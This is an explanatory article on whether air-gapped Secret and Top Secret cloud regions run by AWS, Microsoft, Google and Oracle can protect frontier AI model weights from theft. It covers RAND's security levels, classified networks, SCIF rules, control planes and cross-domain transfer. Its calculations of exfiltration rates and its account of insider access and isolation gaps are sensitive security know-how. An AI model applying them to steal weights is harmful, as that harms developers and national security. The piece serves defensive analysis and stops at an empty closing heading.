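# Air-gapped Secret and Top Secret cloud regions as a way to isolate frontier AI models

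## Frontier models, classified data and air-gapped clouds

A classified cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial provider runs for the United States government to hold Secret or Top Secret data on networks separate from the public internet. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all operate such regions or installations. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, which places some very capable models behind the same barriers as state secrets. It is hard to judge whether those barriers could also protect the models from theft, partly because so much about the regions is secret. The public record consists mostly of the providers' claims and the government's published requirements, and outsiders have checked very little of it.

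### Weights, training and serving

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and they are stored as ordinary but very large files. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the usual reference on protecting weights, the research organisation RAND put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes and expected it to grow.

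Training produces the weights. The developer runs the model over a huge body of data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors, repeating the process many times on thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs). RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models that newer ones have since overtaken. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer requests, with the weights fixed. RAND estimated that this cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

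Theft matters because of the difference between those two costs. A thief who copies the weights does not have to pay for the data, chips and research that went into them. According to RAND, the thief then needs only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Nobody monitors how the thief uses the model, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, of a leading model of its day leaking irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

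The size of a model's weights is the defender's main advantage. Terabytes are slow to move and fairly easy to notice on the way out, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion report of July 2026, makes the same point about research ideas in general, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An isolated network therefore protects weights much better than know-how. The advantage is still smaller than the file size suggests. RAND notes that a thief could store each weight in only 4 bits and still have a decent model, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough if the model consists of many semi-separate "experts". It advises defenders to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the original.

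RAND also distinguishes five settings in which the weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, service to the public over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model. A government agency running a developer's model in a classified region comes closest to on-premises deployment.

### Secret, Top Secret and the labels on clouds

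The US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, defines them by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis that officials divide into compartments, and is not a fourth level. To see it, a person needs a clearance and specific admission to the compartment, a combination commonly labeled TS/SCI when the clearance is Top Secret. Special Access Programs similarly restrict access to other closely held projects.

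Three sets of rules come up constantly in connection with classified clouds:

- Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the Defense Department's cloud authorization level for data up to Secret.
- Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 governs how intelligence agencies approve information systems and accept the risk of running them.
- ICD 705 governs the secure rooms and buildings in which people handle compartmented information, known as SCIFs.

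Amazon's cloud business, AWS, claims authorization under both IL6 and ICD 503 for its Secret region.

The May 2026 agreements brought another label, IL7, into the news, but press accounts disagree on what it means. The Defense Department's announcement referred to deploying AI in "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) describes IL7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The German broadcaster DW reported that both levels go up to Secret, which would leave IL7 with no obvious purpose, since IL6 already covers Secret.

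The providers' descriptions support the first reading. Oracle lists Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and names Top Secret and Special Access Programs separately, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026). AWS's page for its Top Secret cloud cites ICD 503 and a federal catalogue of security controls but does not mention IL7. IL7 is therefore most likely shorthand for Top Secret systems that are approved by another route, and "approved for IL7" is not proof that a model has passed a published test one step above IL6.

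### What an air gap is

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap strictly, as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so data crosses only when a person moves it. Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk from one to the other.

Even this is incomplete, because two machines with no cable between them can still communicate by radio. Ben Wilson suggested adding "or wirelessly" in a 2022 message to a mailing list of the forum that sets rules for web certificates. Josefowitz (2022) quotes the message in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*. Commercial usage is looser still. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists three types: a system in its own physical environment, a system that may share a rack with others but not a network, and a "logical" air gap, in which encryption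 and access rules separate systems on the same network. Shirey's definition would exclude the logical air gap.

Isolating an AI model can mean three different arrangements. A single machine with no connections is the easiest to reason about, but it is of little use as a cloud, and an attacker can still reach it through whatever people carry in. A separate network can hold thousands of machines and many users who reach each other freely, while data passes to and from other networks only at a few guarded points. A public cloud with strict firewalls stays connected to the internet and relies on software to decide which traffic gets through. A mistake in that software or its settings can expose the systems behind it to an attacker anywhere in the world.

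A classified region is a separate network with guarded transfer points. AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud and, on the same page, offers dedicated high-bandwidth links from customers' own networks. Both can be true only if "isolation" means being cut off from the internet and less trusted networks. People in the field call the more classified of two separated networks the high side and the other the low side.

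Such a region also has an air gap in Shirey's sense if a person carries data across on a disk. If an approved device (a cross-domain solution) inspects files and forwards them automatically, the link is closer to what Shirey's glossary calls a gateway. "Air-gapped" usually covers both cases when applied to classified clouds, so it is safest to read it as meaning no network connection to the internet or to less trusted networks, except through controlled transfer points.

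### RAND's five security levels

The isolation that model weights need depends on who wants to steal them, and RAND bases its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) on the type of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and had the experts estimate which attackers could carry out each one.

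| Level | Attackers it should stop | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Ordinary cloud data centres, access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Storage on servers only, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | A few central stores, and interfaces that make copying hard |
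| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate setups with hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that cannot output the weights |

Some practice has been far from the top of this table. Keeping weights on researchers' laptops would be enough to fail SL2, and the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI on data centres and model weights, says this still sometimes happens.

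RAND's isolation requirements become stricter from SL3 to SL4. At SL3, it accepts a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for sensitive but unclassified government work. If staff want to run arbitrary code on the weights, either the output must be capped, for instance at less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, or the network must have no outside connections. SL4 extends the cap to every network connection out of the protected setup and requires hardware to enforce it, for example through low-bandwidth cables. The suggested limit is 5 percent a year. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these rules but that a "more boutique service" might. A classified region is arguably such a service, though there is no public information on whether any region enforces such a cap.

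One of the two designs SL5 allows is a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave it per month by any means, including on disks carried out by hand. Several people must review and approve each removal, and removals should be rare.

Under that cap, copying out a one-terabyte model at 50 gigabytes a month would take 20 months, but only two if a useful copy is a tenth of the size, as RAND tells defenders to assume. The SL4 ceiling for a one-terabyte model is twelve times tighter, at 50 gigabytes a year. Since SL5 includes the SL4 measures, network connections would still have to stay under the lower ceiling. The monthly allowance would therefore matter mainly for data that people carry out by hand, where human review provides most of the protection.

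The other SL5 design adapts the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without revealing it. A version for AI would hold the weights themselves and permit only inference and limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). RAND expected training to take place on isolated networks and all everyday serving to run in these modules, but it knew of no existing implementation. In 2024 it concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible."

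SL5, the top level, calls for protection equivalent to what the rules for TS/SCI data require, although the government need not accredit the site. A Top Secret region holding model weights could satisfy every rule for Top Secret data and still fall short of SL5, which has many other requirements, including eight independent layers of security and severe restrictions on hardware and software suppliers.

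The experts also disagreed about what it takes to stop a determined state. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers. Some considered limits on output extremely useful, but others considered them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. The upper levels are best read as a reasoned estimate, since nobody has tested a complete SL5 system against the attackers it is meant to stop.

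RAND's June 2024 revision changed little of substance. The main later development is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force with participants from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. It describes the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft keeps the air gap and widens the goal from keeping weights secret to also preventing sabotage and keeping systems available.

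Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on ICD 705, but they replace government clearances with private vetting and let a company's own security chief accredit the site. They say they do not know whether private vetting is good enough. They also leave a detailed mapping from IL6 to SL5 to future revisions, so developers cannot yet tell from the draft how much of SL5 an IL6 region would meet. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, has since proposed a national effort to reach the top level.

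### Government data and developers' weights

Classified regions exist to keep government data from getting out, and at first sight protecting a developer's model weights is the same task. Both depend on controlling what leaves, and a terabyte-sized file ought to be hard to remove from a Top Secret network unnoticed.

The two owners, however, trust different people. The government decides who may use a classified region, the provider's cleared staff run it, and the developer is a supplier. Under RAND's levels, the developer is in charge. From SL3 upward, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and SL4 bars third parties from the protected setup entirely. To the developer, the agency and the cloud provider are both third parties. RAND provides for on-premises deployment at SL5, but expects it to rely on the special modules that nobody had yet built.

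An air-gapped region does not protect copies of a model held elsewhere. A developer that sells the same model to the public keeps its weights on servers that answer requests from the internet, and a thief has no reason to attack a Top Secret region if those servers are easier to reach. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways defences fail.

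## How the four providers separate their classified regions

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell what they call an air-gapped cloud, but the products range from sets of data centres more than a thousand miles apart to a computer in a rugged case. Even the largest connect to government networks with hundreds of thousands of users, so they are less isolated than the name suggests. The air-gapped clouds have their own buildings, network links and logins, but share most of their software and hardware designs with the commercial cloud.

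### The regions and their history

AWS was the first of the four providers to open a classified region. It dates Top Secret-East to 2014 and calls it the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. It added a Secret region in 2017 and Top Secret-West in December 2021. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* reported at the time that Top Secret-East was in northern Virginia and that AWS had won a $600 million CIA cloud contract almost eight years earlier. AWS disclosed only that Top Secret-West was over 1,000 miles away. AWS added Secret-West in October 2025, giving it two regions at each level (AWS, 2025). The newer regions have several "Availability Zones", groups of data centres with separate power and networking, so an agency can keep working if one site fails.

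Microsoft started Azure Government Secret with two regions more than 500 miles apart and later announced a third, along with IL6 authorization. Azure Government Top Secret became generally available in August 2021, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021). It launched with more than 60 services, when the Secret cloud had 73. Microsoft says it has "multiple geographically separate regions" but does not say how many. At the end of 2021, Defense One described Microsoft as the only AWS rival accredited to host Top Secret data.

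Google, by contrast, offers a self-contained version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which runs on racks in Google's own data centres or elsewhere. Leigh Palmer, a Google vice-president, reported in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that it had been approved for Secret and Top Secret work in the intelligence agencies, but only for Top Secret work in the Defense Department. The department's Secret-level approval, IL6, came later, and Palmer (2025) announced it in May 2025 in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*. Google therefore had the department's Top Secret approval before its Secret one, which suggests that separate officials decide on each level independently.

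The IL6 approval also covers a portable appliance, which fits in a rugged case or a rack and can "remain disconnected indefinitely". Google intends it for jobs such as field translation in places with poor or no network connection.

Oracle sells two similarly named products to different customers. Its National Security Regions serve the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies at Secret and Top Secret. Its Isolated Region is for other governments and private companies, and runs in the customer's own data centre. Oracle says an Isolated Region can start with three racks, and names the Singapore Armed Forces as a customer. The customer's government decides what secrets an Isolated Region may hold, so it is not automatically a US classified region.

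| Offering | Date | Level | Form | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret-East | 2014 | Top Secret | Region | AWS |
| AWS Secret | 2017 | Secret | Region | AWS |
| AWS Top Secret-West | December 2021 | Top Secret | Region | AWS |
| AWS Secret-West | October 2025 | Secret | Region | AWS |
| Azure Government Secret | In service by 2021 | Secret | Three regions | Microsoft |
| Azure Government Top Secret | August 2021 | Top Secret | Several regions | Microsoft |
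| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | IL6 in May 2025, Top Secret earlier | Secret and Top Secret | Racks in a data centre or at a forward site | Google, the customer or a partner |
| Google air-gapped appliance | IL6 in May 2025 | Secret | Portable case or rack unit | The customer |
| Oracle National Security Regions | In service by 2026 | Secret and Top Secret | Regions | Oracle |
| Oracle Isolated Region | On sale in 2026 | Set by the customer's government | Three racks or more on the customer's site | Oracle, the customer or a partner |

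The last column matters for protecting model weights because the operator's staff have physical access to the machines. In a region run by AWS or Microsoft, the agency rents capacity and holds no hardware. With Google's appliance, however, military customers have what Google calls "sole custody" of the equipment and its data. Oracle (2026) estimates that an Isolated Region needs about 50 of the customer's or partner's staff at first.

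Nearly everything in the table comes from the providers. Defense One and Redmondmag confirm some dates, but mostly by reporting company announcements. The formal approvals exist but are not simply posted online. For example, Microsoft tells customers to request its latest IL6 letter from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which issues it.

### The networks behind the air gap

Users reach a classified region through a government network, which at the Secret level is mainly SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network). Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* summarizes DISA's rule that an IL6 cloud is a SIPRNet "enclave" and that its processing, storage and management systems may connect only to SIPRNet.

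The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the main network for Top Secret intelligence, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS). Microsoft says its Top Secret cloud is "natively connected to classified networks" but does not name them, though JWICS is probably one.

An unofficial estimate puts SIPRNet at about 500,000 users, including people at several agencies and some foreign partners. Doug Cossa, then the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, gave an official figure for JWICS at a 2023 conference, saying it had "over a million users" (Breaking Defense, 2023). JWICS links military bases, intelligence sites and other local networks around the world, according to Federal News Network. The Air Force's share alone included more than 100 sites and 38 separate older domains when the service began consolidating them, according to Joint Base San Antonio.

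An air gap separates a Top Secret region from billions of internet users, but about a million people are on the same side of the gap as the region. Most of them have no account in any given cloud, and a JWICS login does not give access to an agency's virtual machines. They can still be much closer to those machines than any outsider. Jack Teixeira, the 21-year-old airman who leaked classified documents on Discord in 2023, had JWICS access as a computer technician, and Air Force investigators found that this let him view intelligence on classified systems.

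The networks are also fast enough to weaken the protection that model weights get from their size. An archived DISA page, *Secret IP*, lists SIPRNet access rates from 56 kilobits to 1 gigabit per second, and ExecutiveGov (2018) reported that DISA had raised the network's capacity from 1 to 10 gigabits. A one-terabyte file would take about four and a half years at the slowest of those rates and about 13 minutes at the fastest, though real transfers would be slower because users share the links. The output caps that RAND proposes would have to apply at the edge of the model's enclave, because limits at the edge of SIPRNet or JWICS would not stop a copy that stays on the classified side.

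Long-distance links on these networks depend on encryptors, devices at each end that scramble the data so that anyone tapping the line can't read it. According to the *Secret IP* page, SIPRNet customers must supply their own encryption devices, and ExecutiveGov reports that DISA offers a type called the High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor. Separation between networks therefore depends partly on encryption, even where the data centres are physically separate.

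Redmondmag describes Microsoft's government clouds as having their own network fibre, separate from the commercial service. An agency can reach Azure Government Secret through the classified networks. Microsoft says an agency can also use a private connection arranged by a connectivity provider or connect directly at a Microsoft location. None of these routes uses the public internet.

Outsiders have examined parts of SIPRNet more closely than the clouds attached to it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) checked whether the Army, Navy and Air Force had fixed problems found in earlier audits. It covered physical safeguards and software ones, such as firewalls and permission settings, at six bases, including Fort Hood in Texas and Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Someone might try to reach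 a Secret cloud from any SIPRNet access point.

### Buildings and stray signals

Classified data centres need approved buildings, and ICD 705 sets the rules for those that hold compartmented information. Microsoft says its Top Secret facilities have ICD 705 accreditation and has claimed the same standard for its Secret ones. Oracle says its Top Secret data centres comply with ICD 705. AWS refers more broadly to intelligence community directives in its Secret-West announcement, and Palmer's announcements for Google do not mention ICD 705.

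The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the details for walls, floors, doors, windows and anything that pierces the perimeter, such as a duct. It also covers alarms, soundproofing, telephones and portable electronics. The underlying standard, *ICS 705-1* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists the dangers as forced or covert entry, people seeing or overhearing secrets, and signals leaking from equipment.

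This means that people who work there must leave phones and other personal devices outside. Emersion Design (2026), an architecture firm, describes lockers in a vestibule just before the secure perimeter. *An overview of what's required for the construction of a SCIF*, by the builder Adamo Security, says that while people are inside, the door system requires two proofs of identity, such as a card and a PIN. When the facility is empty, motion sensors and door switches monitor it. Emersion Design says that this alarm system must be separate from the door controls and the fire alarm, and must have its own emergency power.

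Two buildings that satisfy ICD 705 can differ considerably, because a government accrediting official weighs the threats to each site and may accept a substitute that protects at least as well as the standard measure, or ask for more than the standard. The specification warns that makers of containers and prefabricated rooms sometimes wrongly claim their products can be accredited without changes. The same caution applies to clouds delivered as racks, since a highly secure rack can be installed in an unsuitable room.

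Computers, screens and cables leak weak electromagnetic signals, and a listener with the right equipment can sometimes reconstruct the data from them. The government calls the study and control of these emissions TEMPEST. A specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority decides how much shielding a given site needs. According to In Compliance, a trade magazine, ordinary ICD 705 construction does not provide the radio shielding that NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency standard, requires. ICD 705 accreditation therefore does not prove that a data centre has that level of shielding. The four providers' public descriptions give no shielding figures, so an outsider cannot compare them on this point.

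All of this is separate from the commercial cloud in the plainest way, because the buildings are different buildings.

### Hardware and shared code

The IL6 rules also require the whole cloud to run on dedicated infrastructure, physically separate from any customer outside the federal government, including state and local governments. DISA accepts virtual separation between federal customers at the same level, so two agencies can use the same physical server with only software keeping their work apart. A developer whose model runs in such a region might share hardware with unrelated government programs, unless its agreement rules this out. Google's appliance avoids this problem by serving a single customer.

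Much of what runs on the machines comes from the providers' commercial business. Microsoft says it developed Azure Government Secret using the "same principles and architecture" as commercial Azure. Oracle promises that its National Security Regions offer every service of its public regions "at technical parity", except those that are specialized or cannot pass certification. Google bases its air-gapped product on open-source software and "commercial prebuilt hardware".

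This is the main attraction for agencies, since they get software that thousands of companies already use and test. It also means the classified copy probably has most of the same bugs. If researchers find a flaw in the software that keeps customers apart on a shared server, the provider can fix its commercial regions quickly, but it has to carry the fix across the air gap to repair the classified ones. Until then, an internet attacker cannot easily exploit the flaw in the classified regions, but someone already on SIPRNet or JWICS might.

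Sharing extends to the hardware supply chain, where Google and Oracle both claim to take extra precautions. Palmer says the hardware meets strict supply-chain requirements and that a dedicated team examines "select components" for weaknesses, which implies that it does not examine all of them. For the Isolated Region, Oracle says it designs and tests its own servers and tracks them from factory to the customer's data centre. It also says it wipes and reinstalls the firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine, each time it sets up a server.

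These steps make it harder to tamper with a component after it leaves the factory. They protect less against design flaws in processors or accelerators that the provider buys from the same suppliers as everyone else. The providers' public claims don't show that any classified region meets SL5's restrictions on suppliers.

### Control plane, identity and keys

People administer a cloud through its control plane, the software used to open accounts, set permissions, start machines and install updates. If the commercial control plane also managed a classified region, an attacker who broke into that control plane could get into the classified region, and housing the region in a separate building would do little to prevent this.

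AWS groups its regions into what it calls partitions. AWS's *Partitions* explains that every region belongs to exactly one partition and that each partition has its own identity system. Credentials from one partition do not work in another, and features that copy data between regions cannot copy it between partitions. AWS gives its commercial regions, its Chinese regions and GovCloud as examples. Prowler, which makes a security-scanning tool, documents further "secret partitions" that are air-gapped from the internet and that its scanner has no built-in way to examine.

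A partition alone does not create an air gap. GovCloud and the Chinese regions have separate identity systems, but customers reach them over the internet. According to AWS's *Global services*, AWS also runs the control planes of some services, such as public DNS, from the commercial partition, and machines in other partitions can use those services over the internet. A classified partition has to do without these services or run its own versions.

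AWS changes permissions for all its commercial regions through a single control plane in the us-east-1 region in Virginia, and each region has a local system that checks requests. GovCloud has its own control plane in its western region. AWS has not published where the control planes for its Secret and Top Secret partitions are, but each partition presumably contains its own, because a region that depended on us-east-1 would not be isolated in any useful sense.

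The other three providers describe the same principle in less detail. The IL6 rule that Microsoft must follow covers management systems as well as data. Google says its air-gapped product uses a local control plane and never needs to connect to Google Cloud. Oracle manages its National Security Regions from dedicated operations centres that only staff with US government clearances may enter.

Classified regions also have separate controls on who may log in. A Defense Department requirement, reproduced by ATO Pathways, assumes that a provider's administrators at level 6 already hold SIPRNet tokens (smart cards) and certificates from the government's system for national-security networks. Google says a customer using its racks can connect its own user directory. Google then authorizes access to the underlying equipment, and the customer decides who may use what runs on it.

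Encryption keys also stay on the classified side, so a thief who steals a disk can't read its data. Google stores the keys in hardware security modules, the devices that RAND wants to adapt for AI, and lets customers manage their own keys. Ordinary modules protect only the keys, however. Servers must decrypt a model's weights and load them into the accelerators' memory to run it, so an administrator with enough control over those servers may still be able to read the weights.

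### Monitoring

A commercial cloud provider watches for attacks across all its customers at once, but it can only partly include an isolated region in that monitoring. In 2021 Microsoft said it used 8 trillion signals a day from across its business to spot threats. It offers its monitoring tools, then called Azure Security Center and Azure Sentinel, at every classification level. Updates can bring what Microsoft learns from those signals into the classified cloud, but sending the classified cloud's logs back to commercial analysts could expose secrets.

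Google says that detection rules from Mandiant, its security subsidiary, can analyze logs within the air-gapped system. In Oracle's Isolated Region, the customer controls the logs and security analysis, and Oracle says no data leaves automatically. Keeping this data inside helps protect model weights, because a stream of outgoing diagnostic data would be another channel to monitor. However, fewer people see the evidence of an attack, and those who do may not know what the provider has just learned elsewhere.

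### One command in two regions

A user can start a virtual machine on AWS with one line of text in either a commercial or a classified region. Red Hat's *Installing a cluster on AWS into a Secret or Top Secret Region*, a guide to setting up the software company's OpenShift platform, shows how the rest of the setup differs in a classified region. The guide is useful partly because Red Hat is independent of AWS and the government, and its customers would notice errors in the instructions.

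In a commercial region, the administrator can work from a laptop anywhere. The laptop looks up the address of Amazon's service in the public directory of internet names and connects. It then checks the service's certificate, a digital proof of identity, against a list of trusted issuers that came with the operating system. The laptop signs the command using the administrator's credentials. According to AWS, its identity system checks every operation against the stored permissions. If they allow the command, the region picks a server, loads a ready-made system image and starts the machine, which can download whatever else it needs from the internet.

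To work in Amazon's Secret region (us-isob-east-1) or Top Secret region (us-iso-east-1), an administrator needs a terminal on a classified network. The administrator uses the same tool as in Amazon's public regions, but the service's address belongs to a government domain, and machines in these regions cannot reach the public addresses of Amazon's computing and storage services. The regions' certificates come from a private authority that is not on the usual list of trusted issuers, so the administrator has to install that authority's certificate by hand before the tool will accept the connection.

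The classified partition's own identity system then checks the command. It does not accept passwords or keys from the commercial cloud, even if the same person has accounts in both. Red Hat does not publish a system image for these regions, so the customer must upload and register one before any machine can start. In the Top Secret region, AWS does not support public DNS entries, so an OpenShift installation there has to be private.

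A machine running in a classified region is much like a commercial one, but differs in who can start it. A criminal who steals an administrator's commercial AWS credentials can use them from anywhere. To start a machine in a classified region, the criminal would need a terminal on the right network and a separate set of credentials. An authorized administrator who turns against the agency already has both the terminal and the credentials.

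Small differences like these also cause failures. Red Hat's public bug tracker describes one in an installer that already supported the us-iso regions. One of the installer's startup files had grown too large for its original location, so Red Hat moved it to Amazon's storage service. New machines in those regions tried to fetch the file before they trusted the private certificate authority, so they refused the connection and the installation failed.

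## How data, software and model weights cross the gap

Security patches, new services, AI models and fixes for bugs like the one in Red Hat's installer all have to cross the air gap to reach a classified region. Staff can carry files across on a disk or send them through a cross-domain solution, which inspects them on the way. Either way, it is much easier to move data in than out. The checks that work on documents reveal very little about a model's weights.

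### An update carried by hand

Google's *Update and patch device* describes how to update its portable air-gapped appliance manually. An administrator first downloads a package from Google's storage service on a connected laptop. The package contains a start-up disk image, a list of the software's components and the main archive, each with its own signature file.

A digital signature lets the recipient check who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The provider computes the signature from the file's contents using its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can run the check, which fails if even one character of the file has changed.

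The laptop checks the signature on Google's download script before running it. The administrator copies the files to a USB drive, carries it to a machine inside the air-gapped environment and repeats the check there, in case someone has altered the files on the way. The check only works if the public key is genuine. If the key travels on the same drive as the files, anyone who tampers with the drive can replace both, so the air-gapped machine needs a copy of the key that arrived separately.

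The administrator then confirms the version number, logs in and requests the permissions needed for an upgrade. A single command tests whether the machine and its storage are ready and loads the new software into a local store. It then upgrades the management software, the services, the operating systems, the network switch and the storage, waiting for each step to finish before starting the next.

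Google's instructions do not include a malware scan, so an agency that wants one has to add it, ideally on a separate machine before the drive reaches the appliance.

Carrying data across the gap on disks is tedious. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, recalls that moving data between unclassified and classified systems often meant burning CDs by hand. A one-terabyte model would fill more than 1,400 CDs of 700 megabytes each. It would fit on one modern portable drive, which is as convenient for a thief taking the model out as for the agency bringing it in.

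### How a cross-domain solution works

A cross-domain solution allows transfers between networks that are normally separate, whereas a firewall restricts traffic between networks that are normally connected, according to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024). Firewalls mostly join networks at the same security level and forward their traffic. A cross-domain solution joins networks at different levels, accepts only a few kinds of data and never forwards the original network traffic. The briefing's definition, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both manual and automatic transfers.

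The most widely deployed type, the access solution, moves no files. It sends a user's keystrokes and mouse movements down to a less classified network and brings the screen image back up. An analyst at a Top Secret terminal could use an AI model on a Secret network this way, without anyone moving the weights. However, everything the analyst typed would reach the Secret network, so the analyst would not be allowed to include Top Secret information in questions.

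Software and weights need a transfer solution, which usually includes a data diode. AWS (2020) describes a common design in which a single strand of optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Nobody can reverse the flow by changing a setting, because the receiving end has no transmitter.

Most internet connections rely on replies to confirm that each piece of data has arrived, but the diode blocks replies. A transfer solution therefore ends the incoming connection, extracts the data and resends it using a simpler protocol that needs no replies (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2019). This "protocol break" also stops attacks that depend on malformed network traffic from reaching the high side. A two-way solution should have two physically separate paths, each with its own diode and filters.

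The filters block everything except data of an expected type. They check each file against a strict description of what that type of file may contain. For example, New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, the GCSB, suggests checking that number fields contain only numbers and that text is within length limits. Its manual requires this kind of validation for data classified Confidential and above.

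Antivirus software looks for already identified malware, so the Australian guide recommends converting files where possible. The system takes a document apart, discards anything that doesn't belong in that format and builds a clean copy. It unpacks archives and treats each file inside separately. Some conversions are designed to lose information. For instance, turning a text document into pictures of its pages keeps the words but destroys any program hidden in the file.

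*Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that cross-domain security is "not just a single appliance" between two networks, so buying an approved device is only part of the work. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the guidance describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, and the centre is retiring its older import and export designs.

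### The providers' own transfer services

Customers cannot put their own hardware in AWS data centres, so AWS offers a transfer service called AWS Diode. Customers put files in Amazon's ordinary cloud storage and use software commands to send them to a region at another classification level. AWS says the service accepts several file types and can move compiled code, the machine-readable form in which most programs run. Developers can therefore automate every step from writing a program to installing it on the high side.

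AWS wrote that description in December 2020. *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (AWS, 2020), a chapter of the same paper, now carries a notice that it is for historical reference only. Mohseni's 2025 announcement is more current and comes from a government customer, DISA, which received approval to use an AWS cross-domain service to move data between the unclassified and Secret halves of Citadel, its software-development platform. Mohseni reports that the process is faster than burning discs but doesn't say how much faster.

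Microsoft's equivalent is Azure Data Transfer. *Azure Data Transfer authorized for Azure Government Secret and generally available* (Foster, 2023) announced that the service had received IL6 authorization and could move software from Azure Government to Azure Government Secret. Users drag and drop files in the normal Azure web portal. Content filters inspect the files, and hardware enforces the one-way transfer. Foster says Microsoft was the first cloud provider to both get this authorization and meet the National Security Agency (NSA) "Raise the Bar" requirements.

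An update sent over a one-way link goes through much the same steps as one carried on a USB drive. The developer packages and signs it on the low side, then uploads it to the transfer service, which scans it for malware, checks its format and sends it across. Staff on the high side verify the signature again, and a careful operator installs the update on a few test machines before the rest of the region.

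### What Raise the Bar requires

The NSA began Raise the Bar in 2018 to improve cross-domain solutions, whose failures could expose several networks at once. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes a strategy for designing, developing, testing and using every such system that protects US classified information or is sold for export. Adam says the office updates the requirements every year to reflect new threats and newly discovered flaws.

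The best-known rule is that data going to or from a high-threat network must cross a hardware-enforced one-way link, according to the *Cross Domain Solution FAQ* from Owl Cyber Defense, which sells cross domain solutions. High-threat networks include the internet and unclassified government networks, so the rule would apply to most software updates for a classified region. The company's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* adds that developers must build each transfer and filtering function independently, so that one flaw does not defeat them all, and that nobody should be able to bypass the security measures.

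An approved laboratory tests each product. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer does not plan to use. Later changes must also be tested, and the installed system must pass another assessment on site. Adam estimates that a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars. He therefore advises agencies to buy or adapt one from the NSA's approved list, known as the baseline. Only solutions on this list may connect to the Defense Department's classified networks.

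It is hard to tell how strictly the government enforces all this. Adam calls Raise the Bar a set of requirements, but Bachicha, the engineer who leads cross-domain transfer at Sandia National Laboratories, calls it a list of guidelines in the talk *Birds of a Feather* (2022). Green Hills Software, another supplier, notes that a White House memorandum of January 2022 required agencies to report their progress towards compliance and any lack of funding that prevented it, so some systems in use then presumably fell short. Adam adds that Top Secret compartmented networks may follow a different approval process. The NSA keeps the detailed standards on Intelink, a government information-sharing service, so outsiders cannot check a provider's claim of compliance against them.

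### Getting data out

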